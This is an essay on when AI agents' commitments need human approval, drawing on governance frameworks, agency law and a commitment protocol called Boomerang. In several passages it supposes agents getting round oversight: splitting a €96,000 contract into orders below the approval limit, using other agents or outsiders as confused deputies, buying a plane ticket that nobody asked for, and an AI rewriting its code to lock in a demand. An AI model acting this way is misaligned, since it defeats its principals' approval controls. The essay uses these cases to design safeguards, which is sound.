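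Urgent defensive actions cannot wait for human approval, but they differ greatly in what they risk. If an agent disconnects a hacked computer, the owner can reconnect it in minutes. Shooting down a missile is irreversible, but there may be no time for a person to approve it, which leaves only limits set in advance. Retaliation can usually wait for approval, and it can harm bystanders, since the computer that attacked the agent may belong to a hospital whose systems the attacker had hijacked.

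Shavit and colleagues go further and suggest that it may be prudent to prevent AI agents from controlling weapons at all. A ship's crew facing several incoming missiles would probably disagree, because people may be too slow to approve each defensive shot.

### What existing lists reserve

Shavit and colleagues made an early case for approval, arguing that some decisions, such as a large, irreversible financial transaction, may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. They left open whether a user should always have to approve a legal contract. They also proposed that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

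"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. Either the agent's provider or the airline could have required the user's approval before the purchase. More generally, a seller that requires a person's consent for reserved commitments protects even customers whose agents have no approval rule.

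Singapore launched the first version of its framework for AI agents in January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The later version from IMDA lists four kinds of action that may need approval:

- high-stakes actions, including any that may create legal liability
- irreversible actions
- unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
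- actions that the user has chosen to reserve

IMDA also considers how the approver should respond. A yes or no may be enough for access to a database, but a person reviewing a plan may need to edit it, and high-risk actions could require a written reason. In one of its case studies, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy varies how long an approval lasts. Permission to edit files ends with the session, while permission to run a particular command in a project can be permanent. If a later version of an approved command looks suspicious, CodeBuddy requires approval again.

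Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and send high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or uncertain ones to people. They include external actions because a company can reverse a mistake inside its own systems, but needs the other organisation's cooperation or a court to undo a binding deal. By then, a supplier may have shipped the goods. They therefore want people to give explicit approval before an agent makes an irreversible or high-value deal. They also want both agents to restate the agreed terms in a standard form so that people can spot a misunderstanding.

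All three documents describe roughly the same class of commitments, but "irreversible" is too broad a label for it. IMDA counts sending a communication as irreversible, which is literally true. But if a person had to approve every email and each review took ten minutes, an agent that sends 300 emails a day would keep ten reviewers busy. The rule for reserving commitments has to consider their size as well as whether they can be reversed.

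None of the lists singles out threats, concessions to threats or commitments that bind later systems. Reid and colleagues recommend giving agents ways to make enforceable promises, such as smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically), as a defence against dishonest bargaining. Smart contracts could also make threats enforceable, so a company that adopts this advice should let only people decide whether to put a threat into one.

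### Acts that a person must perform personally

The law has long reserved some acts for the person concerned. The Montana Legislature's *What acts agent may perform*, a rule dating from 1895, allows an agent to do anything the principal might do except acts that need the principal's personal attention. Such laws were written for human agents, but their categories are useful.

Florida's law on powers of attorney, published by the Florida Senate, has three levels:

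- An agent may do what the document specifically authorises. A clause that lets the agent do "all acts that the principal can do" grants no authority at all.
- For seven kinds of act, including making gifts, creating a trust and changing who inherits an account, the principal must also sign or initial beside that particular power.
- An agent may never vote in a public election for the principal, make or revoke the principal's will, or swear to what the principal personally knows. Nor may an agent perform a contract for the principal's personal services, or use powers the principal holds as a trustee or court-appointed guardian.

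The middle level would suit AI agents well. A manager setting up a purchasing agent could be required to initial separate lines to let it sign contracts longer than a year, make exclusive deals and accept penalty clauses. People click through general terms without reading them, but a line that needs its own initials at least states which power the manager is granting.

In England and Wales, nobody may use the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2005) to consent to marriage, sexual relations or an adoption on behalf of someone who cannot make their own decisions, or to vote for them. The official notes, *Excluded decisions*, explain that even a court cannot give the missing consent to an adoption under the Act. Adoption law has its own rules for proceeding without that consent.

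The five tests don't explain these rules very well. A single vote is small, and a person can revoke a will at any time before death. The law reserves these acts because their point is that a particular person chose. It lets agents make many much larger commitments. In Florida, for example, an agent with the right authority can sell the principal's home, though if the principal is married, the spouse must join in the sale. Reserving major contracts for people would therefore need new rules. The argument for them would rest on the harm from mistakes, since a contract such as a lease isn't personal in the way a vote or a will is.

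The legal rule on delegating personal acts is also worth copying. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American agency law, an agent's performance of such an act does not count as the principal's. If the law treated unsigned commitments in the reserved class the same way, a company would gain little by skipping approval, because its customers would insist on a signature before relying on the deal. Laws that require an agent's authority to be in writing are a partial precedent. Without the document, the principal is normally not bound, although a court may make an exception if the principal misled the other side.

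A law that denies legal force to commitments no person has approved can reserve contracts for people, because contracts need courts to enforce them. An agent could still make threats, since it can carry them out without legal force.

The American Law Institute also describes when a principal can validly consent to an act by an agent that would otherwise be disloyal, such as buying from a company the agent owns. The agent must disclose every fact it knows, or should know, that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement, unless the principal already knows it or doesn't want to know it. The consent must cover a specific act, or a type of act that could be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. A sign-off rule could borrow both conditions. Under the first, an approval would not count if the agent had left the penalty clause out of its summary.

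### Splitting a commitment

Suppose a company requires human approval for any commitment above €10,000. An agent arranging a €96,000 service contract could place twelve monthly orders of €8,000 without needing approval. It might do this without intending to evade the rule, if developers trained it to finish tasks quickly and it learned that smaller orders go through faster.

The usual answer is to add up commitments over time, both for each supplier and for the company as a whole. Even then, the order that crosses the limit may be for only €40. A reviewer who sees only that order will approve it, so the approval request has to show all the earlier commitments that count toward the limit.

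Commitments are harder to add up when they are not sums of money. A series of agreements might each give one distributor exclusive rights in one country. Each looks minor, but together they could leave the company unable to sell its own product anywhere in Europe. A simple total would not show this, so somebody has to review the whole set periodically.

An agent can also divide the work among other agents. Reid and colleagues describe a "confused deputy", an agent that has permission to do something and does it at the request of an agent that lacks permission. They recommend checking authority at every step and giving each helper less authority than the agent that called on it. Such checks may not catch a case that Shavit and colleagues raise, in which an agent that is allowed to send emails, but not to take some other action, persuades a person outside the company to take that action.

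### Approving the trigger

A person may approve a rule long before it has any effect. Suppose a sales manager approves a promise to match any competitor's price for a year. The company sells 10,000 units that cost it €50 each. If a competitor starts giving its product away to win customers, the company could lose €500,000, and nobody will ask the manager again. The manager made the commitment by approving the promise, although it may have looked like a routine setting at the time.

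A promise that customers can rely on, such as one to match competitors' prices, obliges the company to act, whereas an advance mandate only permits the agent to act, and the principal can normally cancel it. Approving such a promise should count as approving the worst result it can produce, and the request should state that result as a figure. A manager asked to approve "match competitors' prices, maximum loss €500,000" would probably ask for a price floor.

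Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear retaliation system, is an extreme example of permission given in advance. By the time the leaders' permission would have taken effect, nobody could have asked them whether they still wanted to retaliate.

### Silence as consent

Software can also treat a request as approved if nobody objects within a day. People then supervise commitments instead of approving them, even if the company still calls the process approval.

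Suppose a reviewer who can handle 30 requests a day receives 100. If the company approves unanswered requests by default, 70 commitments a day take effect unread, and it may not notice until one goes wrong. Refusing them by default makes the shortage of reviewers visible, because 70 deals a day lapse and the sales staff will soon complain. Managers will then come under pressure to change the default.

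If requests are approved when nobody answers, a dishonest supplier can send dozens of trivial ones and hope that a bad one goes through unread. The same tactic can only block honest deals if unanswered requests are rejected, which is usually less harmful. The company could limit how many requests each supplier may have waiting.

Sometimes doing nothing is the dangerous option, as when a factory's fire insurance is about to expire. In that case, it is best for someone to approve the renewal in advance, within a price limit. A general rule that treats silence as approval would also protect the insurance, but it would let every other commitment go through whenever nobody responded.

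### Provisional agreements

Two agents can agree on terms within seconds under a provisional agreement, which lapses unless a person confirms it by a deadline. Reid and colleagues recommend a different safeguard, a clearance period that gives a principal time to intervene before a transaction takes effect. Unlike a provisional agreement, which ends if nobody looks at it, a clearance period helps only if somebody notices the problem.

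The right to walk away from a provisional deal benefits the side that holds it at the other side's expense. Suppose a buyer's agent provisionally agrees to buy 1,000 tonnes of grain at €100 a tonne, and the buyer has a day to confirm. When the day ends, the market price is equally likely to be €103 or €97. At €103, the buyer will confirm and gain €3,000. At €97, the buyer will let the deal lapse and buy elsewhere. The delay is therefore worth €1,500 to the buyer on average.

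A deposit can solve this, because a buyer that forfeits €3,000 by not confirming no longer gains by walking away when the price falls. The deposit also protects the seller, so a buyer that confirms later can compete with one that commits immediately, even without a common pause.

But the deposit also puts pressure on the approver, who will confirm a bad deal if it would lose less than €3,000. A shorter deadline allows a smaller deposit. If prices move at random, the typical change grows with the square root of time, so the change over one hour is about a fifth of the change over 24 hours. With a one-hour deadline, a deposit of roughly €600 would be enough.

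Long chains of provisional agreements are fragile. A freight broker's promise to a customer may depend on a haulier, whose promise depends on a warehouse. If five companies must each confirm, and each independently does so 95 per cent of the time, all five confirm only 77 per cent of the time. Provisional agreements therefore suit a few large contracts better than many small, interdependent ones.

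### Boomerang

Deposits don't help when two parties have bound themselves to incompatible demands. A protocol called Boomerang addresses this by making every commitment tentative for a fixed period. In the game of Chicken, a driver who threw the steering wheel out of the window to commit to driving straight would get it back once, and could then keep it or give it up for good.

The protocol needs a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each party publishes a commitment. It has three basic rules:

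1. A commitment becomes binding only after the fixed period, and nobody can shorten the wait.
2. Before the period ends, the party submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and reveals it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early may cancel the commitment, so a party has good reason not to show it to a rival.
3. A party may make its decision depend on another party's only if its own commitment becomes binding later.

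Suppose the tentative period is one day for the two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource. A publishes its demand at 09:00:01 on Monday. B publishes the same demand one second later, without having seen A's.

People on both sides then have until Tuesday morning to notice the clash. Because B's demand becomes binding second, B's approver can submit "withdraw if A keeps its demand". A's approver submits "keep". When both reveal their decisions, A's demand for 60 stands and B is free to accept 40.

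In a single encounter, the conditional decision is never worse for B than keeping its demand whatever A does, and it is sometimes much better. B might keep its demand in the hope that A will withdraw, but if A doesn't, B gets nothing instead of 40. If A does withdraw, B can get 60 either way.

A fourth rule lets the parties improve on a hasty result. Suppose B realises on Monday afternoon that cooperating could increase the total from 100 to 120. B offers A 65 to withdraw its demand, which would leave 55 for B. A can't safely withdraw before B's offer becomes binding, so the rule lets B allow A to make its decision conditional on that later offer. A may refuse and hold out for more, which could use up the remaining time.

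This arrangement suits human sign-off because approving quickly brings no advantage. A company whose director takes 20 hours to decide is in the same position as one whose software decides in a second. But publishing first still brings an advantage, since A's one-second lead gained it 20 per cent of the resource, and no person had to approve the publication. Agents would therefore have a reason to publish ambitious demands early and often. The operator could reduce this incentive by treating all demands published within the same hour as simultaneous and drawing lots for their order, much as a batch auction ignores small differences in speed.

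Getting parties to use the protocol is probably the biggest obstacle. The protocol works only if commitments made elsewhere are less convenient or less believable, and a party that can already bind itself quickly has little reason to join. The others could punish commitments made outside the system, but punishment burdens whoever does it, so each would prefer to leave it to someone else.

The reasoning that leads B to give way may not hold if B expects many more encounters. B may then accept getting nothing this time to gain a reputation for never withdrawing. Making everyone anonymous would prevent this, but it would also stop honest parties from earning trust.

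A party could also get around the secrecy rule through a proxy. It announces that it will keep its demand, then authorizes a reliable third party to submit the sealed decision. If the third party never reveals what it submitted, nobody can use the early-disclosure rule to cancel the commitment, but rivals still have good reason to believe the announcement. An AI that can alter its own code might not need the proxy. Before publishing anything, it could make itself unable to withdraw.

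The protocol also treats a threat like any other commitment. If an extortionist publishes first, everybody expects the victim to give way. An operator would have to exclude such threats and would need people to decide which commitments count as threats.
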